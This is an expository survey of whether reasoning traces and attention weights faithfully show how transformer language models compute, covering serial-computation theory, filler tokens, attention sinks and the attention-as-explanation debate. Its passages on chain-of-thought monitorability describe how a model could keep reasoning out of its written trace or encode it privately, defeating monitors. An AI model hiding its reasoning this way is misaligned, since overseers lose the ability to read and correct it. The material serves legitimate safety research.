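# Chain-of-Thought Traces and Self-Attention Patterns as Evidence About How Language Models Work

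## Reasoning traces, attention patterns and the questions asked of them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a sampling program picks one. Almost all of today's leading models are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer's behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, and looking at them directly reveals almost nothing about why the model gave a particular answer.

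Two other records, reasoning traces and attention patterns, are easier to read. A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the text that a model generates as intermediate steps before its final answer. An attention pattern is a matrix of weights that shows, for each token, how heavily one component of the network draws on each earlier token. Both look like views of the model's thinking. A trace reads like someone working through a problem, and researchers can plot an attention pattern as lines between words. The value of either record as evidence depends on how the model uses it to compute its output.

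### One token at a time

A transformer writes in a loop. The network runs on the whole text so far, the sampling program picks a token, the token joins the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the user's input, M is one run of the network and ⊕ joins the new token to the end. Nothing else passes from one cycle to the next. Software does keep a store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, to save work, but the cache holds nothing that the network would not compute again from the same tokens.

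Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for later tokens. A transformer is a stack of layers, and at each layer the computation for a token can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. Information never moves down the stack, so a result that first appears in layer 60 can reach layer 61 at a later token, but it cannot reach layer 1 unless the model writes it out. For example, if the task is 17 × 24 + 9 and the model has written "408", the next run starts with that number at the bottom of the stack and can use every layer to add 9.

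*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as working memory and argues that any long enough chain of serial steps must pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave this claim a formal basis. Without written steps, a network's depth limits how many serial computations it can perform, and writing T steps raises that limit to T.

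Text that serves as working memory need not explain how a problem was solved. Levy and colleagues give the analogy of a person working on a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval. That person would write down intermediate results, but might do several calculations mentally before writing anything and might use private abbreviations. A visitor who read the board as prose could easily misunderstand the method.

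Their clearer, arithmetical example uses the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all those before it. It needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to compute 42, but the list doesn't contain the rule that produced it. A different program could compute two numbers in each cycle and write down only the second. Another could add 10 to each number before writing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the 10 when it reads them back. This program would work just as well, but its written numbers would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

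The shifted numbers prove only that a private code is possible. Korbak and colleagues think current models are unlikely to use one by default, because training on human text gives a model a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. They concede that this tendency could weaken, and that a model may do relevant reasoning without writing it down.

### What one attention head computes

Attention is the operation that moves information between token positions. The other main part of a layer, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. An attention head is one of many parallel units in a layer, and it computes

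Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The head multiplies each token's current representation by three learned matrices to form a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information relevant to that token, the key is matched against the queries of other tokens, and the value is the information the token contributes to the result. To score each token that the current token can attend to, the head takes the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero.

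The original transformer used d = 64. Suppose a token can draw on three positions, with dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first position would get more than 99.9 percent of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where learning almost stops.

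If the three positions have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted average is about (0.76, 0.33). Changing the first value to (0, 0) lowers the average to (0.09, 0.33). The attention pattern does not change, and two thirds of the weight still falls on the first position, but that position now contributes nothing to the average.

Which positions an attention head attends to is a separate question from what it copies from them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made this distinction precise in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The query and key matrices together determine the attention pattern. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from each position and how it writes that to the position being updated, which the attention pattern alone doesn't show.

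The effects of this split are visible in very small models. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer transformers that look back to the word "keep" and raise the probability of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". The copying half of such a head depends only on "keep", not on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Analyzing the two halves of the head explains an error that would look arbitrary from the outputs alone. The transformers in this analysis had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, and the team reported much less success in understanding the feed-forward parts of normal models.

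### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Each attention head adds its result to the residual stream, a running vector kept at each token position. This vector starts as a representation of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can delete one head's contribution and leave the other heads' contributions in place.

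Attention patterns are harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, a head that attends to the position of "Paris" is attending to the word itself. By the thirtieth layer, earlier heads may have copied other information into that position's residual stream, such as the subject of the sentence or a number from the previous line. A head that attends there may be retrieving this information rather than the word shown in the plot.

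A model also has no single attention pattern. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with many heads, and every head has its own pattern. Anyone who presents one attention map as an explanation has either chosen it from these patterns or averaged many of them.

### Reasoning models and their traces

The earliest way to get a trace was to add "let's think step by step" to the question or show the model a few worked examples. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write long traces, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the choices made in successful attempts more likely.

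The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained a preliminary version of its model DeepSeek-R1, named R1-Zero, without any human-written reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). Rule-based checks rewarded the model for correct answers and for placing its trace between the proper markers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For the full R1, DeepSeek started by fine-tuning on selected long traces, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning. It also trained smaller models to imitate R1's output, which is called distillation, and these did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

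Korbak and colleagues see an important difference between the steps an ordinary model writes on request and the trace of a reasoning model. Training has pushed the ordinary model's steps, like everything else it writes, to look helpful and harmless. When developers reward a reasoning model only for its answers, training shapes the trace only to the extent that the trace helps produce a good answer. The trace may therefore contain things that training would have penalised in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. This is a good reason to expect reasoning models' traces to be more revealing. But rewarding only the answer also removes any pressure to keep the trace legible, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages suggests. R1 itself was not trained purely in this way, since selected examples and a later round of training on preferences also shaped how it writes.

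A model may also write steps that it does not need. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which prompting for steps brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small or negative ones elsewhere. If the model could have answered correctly without a trace, the argument from working memory does not show that the trace contributed to the answer.

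Outsiders often cannot see the trace. OpenAI states in its developer guide that reasoning tokens take up space in the model's context and are billed, but that its programming interface does not return their text. Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation states that the interface returns a summary of the trace for Claude 4 models. For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI does expose the raw trace of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer Armin Ronacher uses that model to explain that the trace and the answer come out as one stream of text, with markers between them, which a program then sorts into separate channels.

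A summary is a different text from the one the model drew on. Researchers cannot cut a summary off halfway, change a sentence and let the model continue from there, and the interface gives no access to attention weights. Outside researchers must run such experiments on models with public weights, and the results may not hold for closed models. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend publishing every trace, because this could tempt developers to train the traces to look safe, which might make them less informative.

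### Description, cause and control

Researchers ask three easily confused questions about traces and attention patterns: whether they describe what the model did, whether they cause its answer, and whether they can be used to change what it does.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes the causes of a model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat the two as independent, since a model may work by methods that no human would find natural. They describe a practical check of faithfulness, in which removing the parts identified as important in an explanation should damage performance and removing the rest should not. The check is less reliable when a network has redundant parts. If two heads do the same job, removing only one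 changes little, so neither looks important, even though removing both changes a lot.

A record can be a cause without being a description. The Catalan list is one example, and a trace made of dots is another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved reasoning tasks while writing only filler tokens, presumably because each extra token allows another pass through the network. The writing helps in that case, although the words explain nothing. Conversely, a model might settle on its answer before the first written step and then accurately describe its grounds, in which case deleting the description would not change the answer.

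An attention pattern is an exact record of the weights in one multiplication. The long dispute over attention as explanation is about whether those weights identify the tokens that mattered for the output. Reasoning traces are open to doubt even as records, because a trace may leave out something that changed the answer. Experimenters test for such omissions by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it.

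Control doesn't follow from either of the other two. An attention head may cause a behaviour and also serve many other purposes, so deleting it damages them all. If a sentence in a model's trace is altered, the model may correct it two lines later. An intervention can also work without anyone understanding why. Pan and colleagues judge that most research on how models reason is still observational, and they name the move from interpretation to control as a major remaining task.

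### The main methods

Resampling estimates the distribution of outcomes by having a model continue a trace many times from a chosen point. If 70 of 100 continuations end in answer A, but only 50 of 100 do after an experimenter replaces one sentence, that sentence probably affected the answer. With 100 runs, each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so detecting small effects takes many more runs.

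KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q, as a single number. It is the sum over all outcomes of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero when the two are identical. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.082 when P is 70/30 and Q is 50/50. The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives about 0.087.

In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it processes a text. For example, a probe might be trained to detect whether the model's answer so far is right. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

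Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular internal activation to produce its output. The researcher runs the model on two different inputs, copies the activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Ablation, a cruder method, sets a component's output to zero or to its average.

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it is generating text. A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to or subtracts from the residual stream. Attention steering instead changes the attention weights, so chosen tokens have more or less influence.

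### When an intervention is a reliable handle

Almost any large disturbance to a network will change its behaviour. An intervention is a reliable way to control that behaviour only if it passes five tests. Suppose a researcher has a steering vector that should make a model check its arithmetic more often.

1. The effect goes in the predicted direction and grows with the dose. More of the vector should bring more checking, at least until the text breaks down, and subtracting it should bring less. A random vector of the same length should do neither.
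2. The effect is specific. If the model also becomes wordier and more hesitant about everything, the vector controls something broader than checking.
3. The effect carries over to new tasks and models. A vector from school arithmetic should still work on physics problems. The vector itself usually cannot move to another model, whose residual stream has a different size and layout, so there the test applies to the recipe for finding it.
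4. It costs little accuracy. A model that checks every line and then gets more answers wrong is no improvement.
5. It beats simply prompting the model. Writing "check your arithmetic" in the question takes no access to the network and almost no effort. An internal intervention that only matches that sentence may still teach researchers something about the mechanism, but there would be little practical reason to use it.

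## What theory says attention weights and written steps can reveal

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and different weights can give the same average. Suppose three tokens have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Attention weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both give the output (0.5, 0.5). Later layers receive the same vector either way, so the model's answer is the same, even though a plot of the weights would highlight different words.

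### When attention weights are not unique

This example depends on a coincidence, since the third value is the midpoint of the other two. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows when alternative weights must exist even without such a coincidence. Take n tokens whose value vectors have length d. If n is greater than d, some changes to the weights leave the weighted average of the values the same. Attention weights must also sum to one, which adds another constraint, so a valid change is guaranteed when n is greater than d + 1. The weights must stay positive too, but every softmax weight is already above zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of valid weights then give exactly the same output.

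With two-dimensional values, this condition requires at least four tokens. For example, if the values are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), splitting attention evenly between the first two tokens gives (0.5, 0.5), and so does splitting it evenly between the last two.

The theorem guarantees that other weights produce the same output, but they may be similar to the original weights. The four values above are the corners of a square. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one corner, its output is close to that corner, and only similar weights can produce it. When attention is diffuse, the alternatives can differ much more, so the problem is worst for the patterns that are already hardest to read.

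Brunner and colleagues also measured the effect in BERT, an early language model whose heads have 64-dimensional value vectors. They split each set of attention weights into a part that the value vectors cancel and a part that affects the output, which they called effective attention. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and grew less alike as texts approached 128 tokens. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on the token that separates sentences, but that peak disappeared in effective attention, so it had no influence on the output. Reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens, far beyond the length at which the problem starts.

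This result has limits. The model did compute one particular set of weights, and the theorem considers alternatives only with the value vectors held fixed. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the dimension of the key vectors also matters. A head computes its scores from queries and keys of limited dimension, so it cannot produce every set of weights that would give the same average of the value vectors. This narrows the realistic alternatives but does not rule them all out.

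### What efficient attention restores

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, call the formal arguments against attention as explanation incorrect. They derive the same condition for non-unique weights, n greater than d + 1, but reject the inference that non-unique weights do not explain the output.

The proposed remedy, efficient attention, removes from the weights any component that changes neither the output nor the sum of the weights. In the three-token example, taking equal weight from the first two tokens and giving it to the third changes neither. Removing that component turns both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Two patterns therefore have the same efficient attention exactly when they give the same output.

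Efficient attention is useful for describing a head's output uniquely, but much less useful for finding out which tokens the head drew on. The result (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) gives the third token an equal share even when the head put no weight on it, and the result is the same when the head used only the third token. Anyone who has the value vectors and the head's output can calculate efficient attention without seeing the original weights, because it re-expresses the output as a mixture of tokens.

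Like effective attention, efficient attention can contain negative weights, although Naim and Asher also claim that it is always a probability distribution. For example, three tokens with one-dimensional values 1, 0 and −1 and attention weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have efficient weights of about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. These sum to one and give the correct output of 0.85, but one is negative. Their proof fails at the induction step, which drops one weight and then treats the rest as if they still summed to one.

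The experiments reused small text classifiers, mostly of designs older than the transformer, from earlier experiments with alternative attention distributions. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones barely changed the predictions, as the algebra implies. Replacing each weight with one minus its value changed them much more. This confirms that attention weights can affect a prediction, which is consistent with the non-uniqueness theorem. But because the second replacement changed the weights so drastically, its effect doesn't show that smaller differences in efficient attention matter.

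### Matching brackets without the expected pattern

Besides the non-uniqueness within one head, separately trained models can solve the same task with different attention patterns. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The bounded version limits nesting to a fixed depth.

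A programmer would solve this task with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket can come next. The matching attention pattern would put most of the weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that looked like this.

Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can predict closing brackets correctly without an attention pattern that shows how it matches them. They studied two-layer models in which the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Under mild conditions, perfect prediction at every length requires a property they call balance, in which the two brackets of a matched pair cancel each other's contribution to the second layer. After "( [ ]", for example, the contributions of the square brackets cancel and only the round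 one is left, so a closing bracket must be round. A head can achieve balance while attending equally to every position, and the feed-forward network then works out the answer from what remains. The resulting attention pattern is completely flat and would look the same for any other task.

Training might still have favoured the stack-like solution, so the team trained small models on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted the closing bracket with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied with the random starting weights. Across 40 starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on one test sequence was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model received position information, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. With one restricted form of the first layer, the difference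 fell to 0.24, so the variation depends heavily on the architecture.

These trained models had not fully learned the rule. They did well on sequences like those in training, but much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. The models closest to balance did best on the longer sequences, and adding a penalty for imbalance during training improved performance there. Attention patterns alone could not have revealed this balance, because it also depends on the value vectors. Wen and colleagues criticize interpreting one head or one weight matrix alone. They say that their results do not contradict research that traces whole circuits through a model.

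### Why written steps add serial computation

The theory of reasoning traces starts from what a transformer cannot do without writing out intermediate steps. Consider five books on a shelf in the order A B C D E, and three instructions: swap the first and second books, then the second and third, then the first and third. The order becomes B A C D E, then B C A D E, then A C B D E. Someone who writes down each new order needs only the latest one and the next instruction to continue.

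A model that answers immediately must combine all the instructions within its layers. It can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so it doesn't need a layer for each instruction. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed. Theorists describe this limit using TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a trace inside TC⁰. Most theorists believe the shelf problem lies outside TC⁰ for lists of unlimited length, but nobody has proved this.

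Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training small transformers to combine long lists of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 percent, the rate for random guessing. Models that wrote the intermediate results could solve the task even with very few layers. To test whether the written steps helped just by providing more information during training, the team also trained models to predict every intermediate result without feeding those results back in as input. These models did not solve the task well either, so the benefit came from having earlier results as input.

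The number of steps matters as well. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the length of its trace, for an input of n tokens:

| Steps written | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
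| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can perform, including the shelf problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

They found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help. The positive results in the last two rows assume idealised attention, in which a head divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects, and slightly modified normalisation. All of these results concern what some setting of the weights could achieve, not what training would find. They also describe what happens as inputs grow, so a large model may well solve a three-step shelf problem in a single pass, and we can't conclude from the theory that the trace was necessary for a short question.

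A trace can be necessary to a model's computation and still omit the rule that produced it. In the proof by Li and colleagues, a transformer simulates a circuit by writing the output of one gate at each step. The position encodings contain the description of the circuit's wiring, and the trace is only a string of zeros and ones. Every later step may depend on that string, but a reader could not follow it without the wiring diagram.

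### Answers from meaningless tokens

Traces can also help when their text carries no information. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small, 34-million-parameter transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model must decide whether any three number tuples in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13 the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both places, which counts as zero without the carry. On lists of 12 three-digit tuples, models that answered immediately reached 66 percent accuracy, close to chance, while models that first received a row of dots reached 100 percent.

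The dots help because the network can add a different pair of tuples at each dot's position, and the next layer can check whether a third tuple completes any of the sums. To confirm that the network used the dots for this computation, Pfau and colleagues froze all of the model except its last attention layer, then retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots available.

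The model did not easily learn to use the dots. Half of its training examples contained written sums that split the problem into independent parts. When training used only dots, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent on lists of 14 items. Models also failed to learn to use dots from written steps that depended on earlier ones, as the steps in most human reasoning do. Commercial models in 2023 had gained nothing from filler tokens, and Pfau and colleagues thought the models available when they wrote were unlikely to benefit either.

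Larger models have since produced different results. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models with no special training on filler text. The prompts put filler (dots, counting sequences or the alphabet) between a question and the place for its answer, and included a few worked examples in the same format. With filler, accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent for Kimi K2. When the task was to add two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 percent.

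Brauer and colleagues then looked for the computation behind the gain with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into token predictions. When the model had to add two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

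Even if a number is readable, the model might not use it to reach its answer. The team therefore took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored results at the dot positions from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the second run's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. This shows that the model used what it had computed at the dots, although it also had other ways to reach an answer.

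The same experiments show how an attention plot can mislead. Without dots, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer position to the question peaked at about 16 percent. With dots, it fell to 3 or 4 percent at the same layer, and much of the attention moved to the dots, which had attended to the question. Someone who looked only at the weights from the answer position might conclude that the model had made little use of the question.

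Filler cannot replace every trace, because an experimenter chooses the dots in advance and the model never gets to write a result and read it back at the bottom layer. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens remains inside TC⁰. Dots can supply more parallel computation, but they cannot solve the shelf problem for long lists if the usual conjectures hold. The activations in DeepSeek V3 fit this account. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

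The type of filler also affects accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B with 17 types of filler. Some types improved four-digit multiplication, but lists of animals or colours reduced accuracy almost to zero when the prompt contained ten worked examples. No type matched ordinary written reasoning.

If a model does worse after an experimenter deletes its trace, it may have lost either information or the extra computation that the trace's tokens allowed. Replacing the trace with harmless filler of the same length helps to separate the two, because any accuracy that the filler restores did not depend on the words. The remaining gap is evidence that the content mattered. The model could still have been using the words as a code that means something different from what a person would read, so experimenters also have to alter the meaning of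 individual steps and check whether the answer changes to match.

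## Observing attention: patterns, correlations and the dispute over explanation

The simplest way to study attention is to run a trained model on ordinary text, record its attention weights and look for regularities. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues did this for BERT with 1,000 Wikipedia passages. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every passage yielded 144 attention patterns. BERT doesn't generate text from left to right, and its tokens can attend in both directions.

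### Heads that track position, grammar and copied text

Some of BERT's attention heads attend mostly to a token at a fixed relative position. On average, four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

Other heads track grammatical links between words. Clark and colleagues treated the word that received the most weight from each word as the head's prediction of a grammatical link, and compared these predictions with human annotations of newspaper text. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.0 percent for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 percent accuracy, compared with 51.7 percent for the best such rule.

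These are the best results from a search over 144 heads. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head beat the positional rule by only 0.2 points. Over all grammatical relations, the best single head reached 34.5 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for the rule. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on all the heads' patterns and on word vectors, it found the right link for 77 percent of words. BERT's attention therefore contains a good deal of grammatical information, spread over many heads. A match with annotations does not show whether BERT needs those heads for its predictions.

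Generative models also have heads that specialise in copying, which Wu and colleagues called retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. Each time the model copied a token from that sentence, they checked which heads had put their largest attention weight on that token in the hidden sentence. Heads that did this often counted as retrieval heads. This links attention to the model's output, so it is better evidence than a match with grammar, but the model might have copied the token without that head. Wu and colleagues therefore also switched the retrieval heads off. The models then often failed to find the hidden fact, whereas switching off other heads at random did little harm.

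### Why the first token gets so much attention

Tokens with little meaning dominate many attention patterns. In BERT's layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the token that separates passages. In generative models, this attention usually goes to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention, and 83 percent in one layer.

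Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted models to process endless text while keeping only part of it in memory, and found that a model breaks down once the first few tokens leave memory. They also trained two small models, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. That model needed only this token to stay stable, while the ordinary one needed several initial tokens.

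Clark and colleagues had already suggested that a head attends to a token such as the separator when the head's function does not apply to the current word. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. The head that links objects to verbs, for example, attends mostly to the separator when the current word is not a noun. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator barely affected BERT's output.

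A sink can be indispensable even though it contributes little to a head's output. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Changing only the sink's weight does not affect the output, because that weight is multiplied by zero. But deleting the sink makes the softmax rescale the other weights to add up to one, so the head's output becomes ten times as large.

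Ran-Milo (2026) proved a version of this idea in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. The proof uses a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. If a head put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens while it should be idle, its value matrix would have to turn those tokens into zero, and the head would then have nothing to average when the trigger came. A one-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its idle attention on the start marker, which carries no content. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. With ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one, a model can solve the task without a sink.

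Real models contain heads of this type. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that activates at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and another in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and idle on encyclopaedia text.

The mask in generative models makes the first token a convenient place for a sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first one, while the first token never receives information from any other. Its representation therefore stays the same whatever text follows.

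Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how models build this anchor. In the Llama and Qwen models they studied, one or two early blocks add extreme values to a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens. Before each later block, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. The extreme entries dominate the rescaled vectors, so the vectors for these tokens are nearly identical in every text and give the heads a fixed target. Blocks near the end of the network cancel the extreme values.

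The extreme values are not essential to sinks, since sinks still formed when Sun and colleagues removed these values by changing the rescaling. They also report that other design and training choices suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's proof, which concerns one kind of task under plain softmax attention.

Ran-Milo lists Mamba, an architecture without softmax attention, among the designs that have no sinks, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses an adapted measure and reports a similar pull towards the first token in Mamba. If that result holds up, softmax cannot be the only cause. Sinks also may not always be idle. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on models that process both images and text in which the sink carries information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. A large weight on the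 first token therefore usually indicates an idle head but does not prove that the head is idle.

### Attention is not Explanation

In 2019, many researchers were presenting words with high attention weights as the reasons for a model's prediction. If they were right, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both in *Attention is not Explanation*.

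Most of Jain and Wallace's models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and keep a running summary at each position. One attention layer averaged these summaries, and a final layer made the prediction. The tasks were classifying texts (film reviews, tweets, news, hospital records), answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained simpler models that processed each word separately before attention combined them.

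"Attention Is Not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word. It ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for the recurrent model, meaning the two rankings put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order, and about 0.65 for a simpler model. On a question-answering task that required two supporting facts, τ averaged 0.17 for the recurrent model and 0.84 for the simpler one. Deleting words one at a time gave similarly weak agreement with attention in the recurrent models, although deletion generally agreed much better with gradients.

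This contrast suggests that recurrence is a cause. In a recurrent network, the summary at one word can contain information from every other word, so a plot that highlights the word may not show what information the model used from that position. The order of many irrelevant words can also lower Kendall's τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but noted that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion.

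To test whether different attention weights change the prediction, they first shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 in classification, or 0.05 in question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset.

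Hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes were one exception. A few words are decisive in those records, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

The non-uniqueness proofs described earlier concern weights that leave a head's output exactly the same. Jain and Wallace required only that the prediction stay nearly the same. In a two-class task the prediction is a single number, so this condition allows far more sets of weights.

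### Deleting the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models classified reviews and questions into five or ten classes, and in half of the designs the final attention layer weighed whole sentences instead of words. Before attention, some designs mixed information across the whole sequence with a recurrent network, some mixed it only between close neighbours, and some skipped this step.

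Removing the most-attended item usually affected the output more than removing a random one. In the sentence-level recurrent models, however, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 percent of test cases, depending on the dataset. This is partly because the inputs are redundant. In a question about football, for example, several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

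Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. Ranking by attention needed fewer than a random order, but ranking the weights by gradient often needed fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the number of texts on which the gradient ranking was better was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking was better. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports the explanation Jain and Wallace proposed for their own weak correlations.

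### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text without checking whether any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent models for binary classification tasks.

They trained models whose attention gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. Learning the weights added almost nothing on these datasets, so they could not be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

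Training the same model from eight random starting points showed how much attention varies when no one deliberately alters it. Attention varied little on short film reviews (the SST dataset) but a lot on records without diabetes, so finding very different attention weights for those records is less surprising.

**Weights as a guide for a simpler model.** They gave the recurrent model's attention weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own, and trained it to make the same classifications. Arbitrary weights should not help, but these helped more than equal weights and more than weights that the simple network learned for itself.

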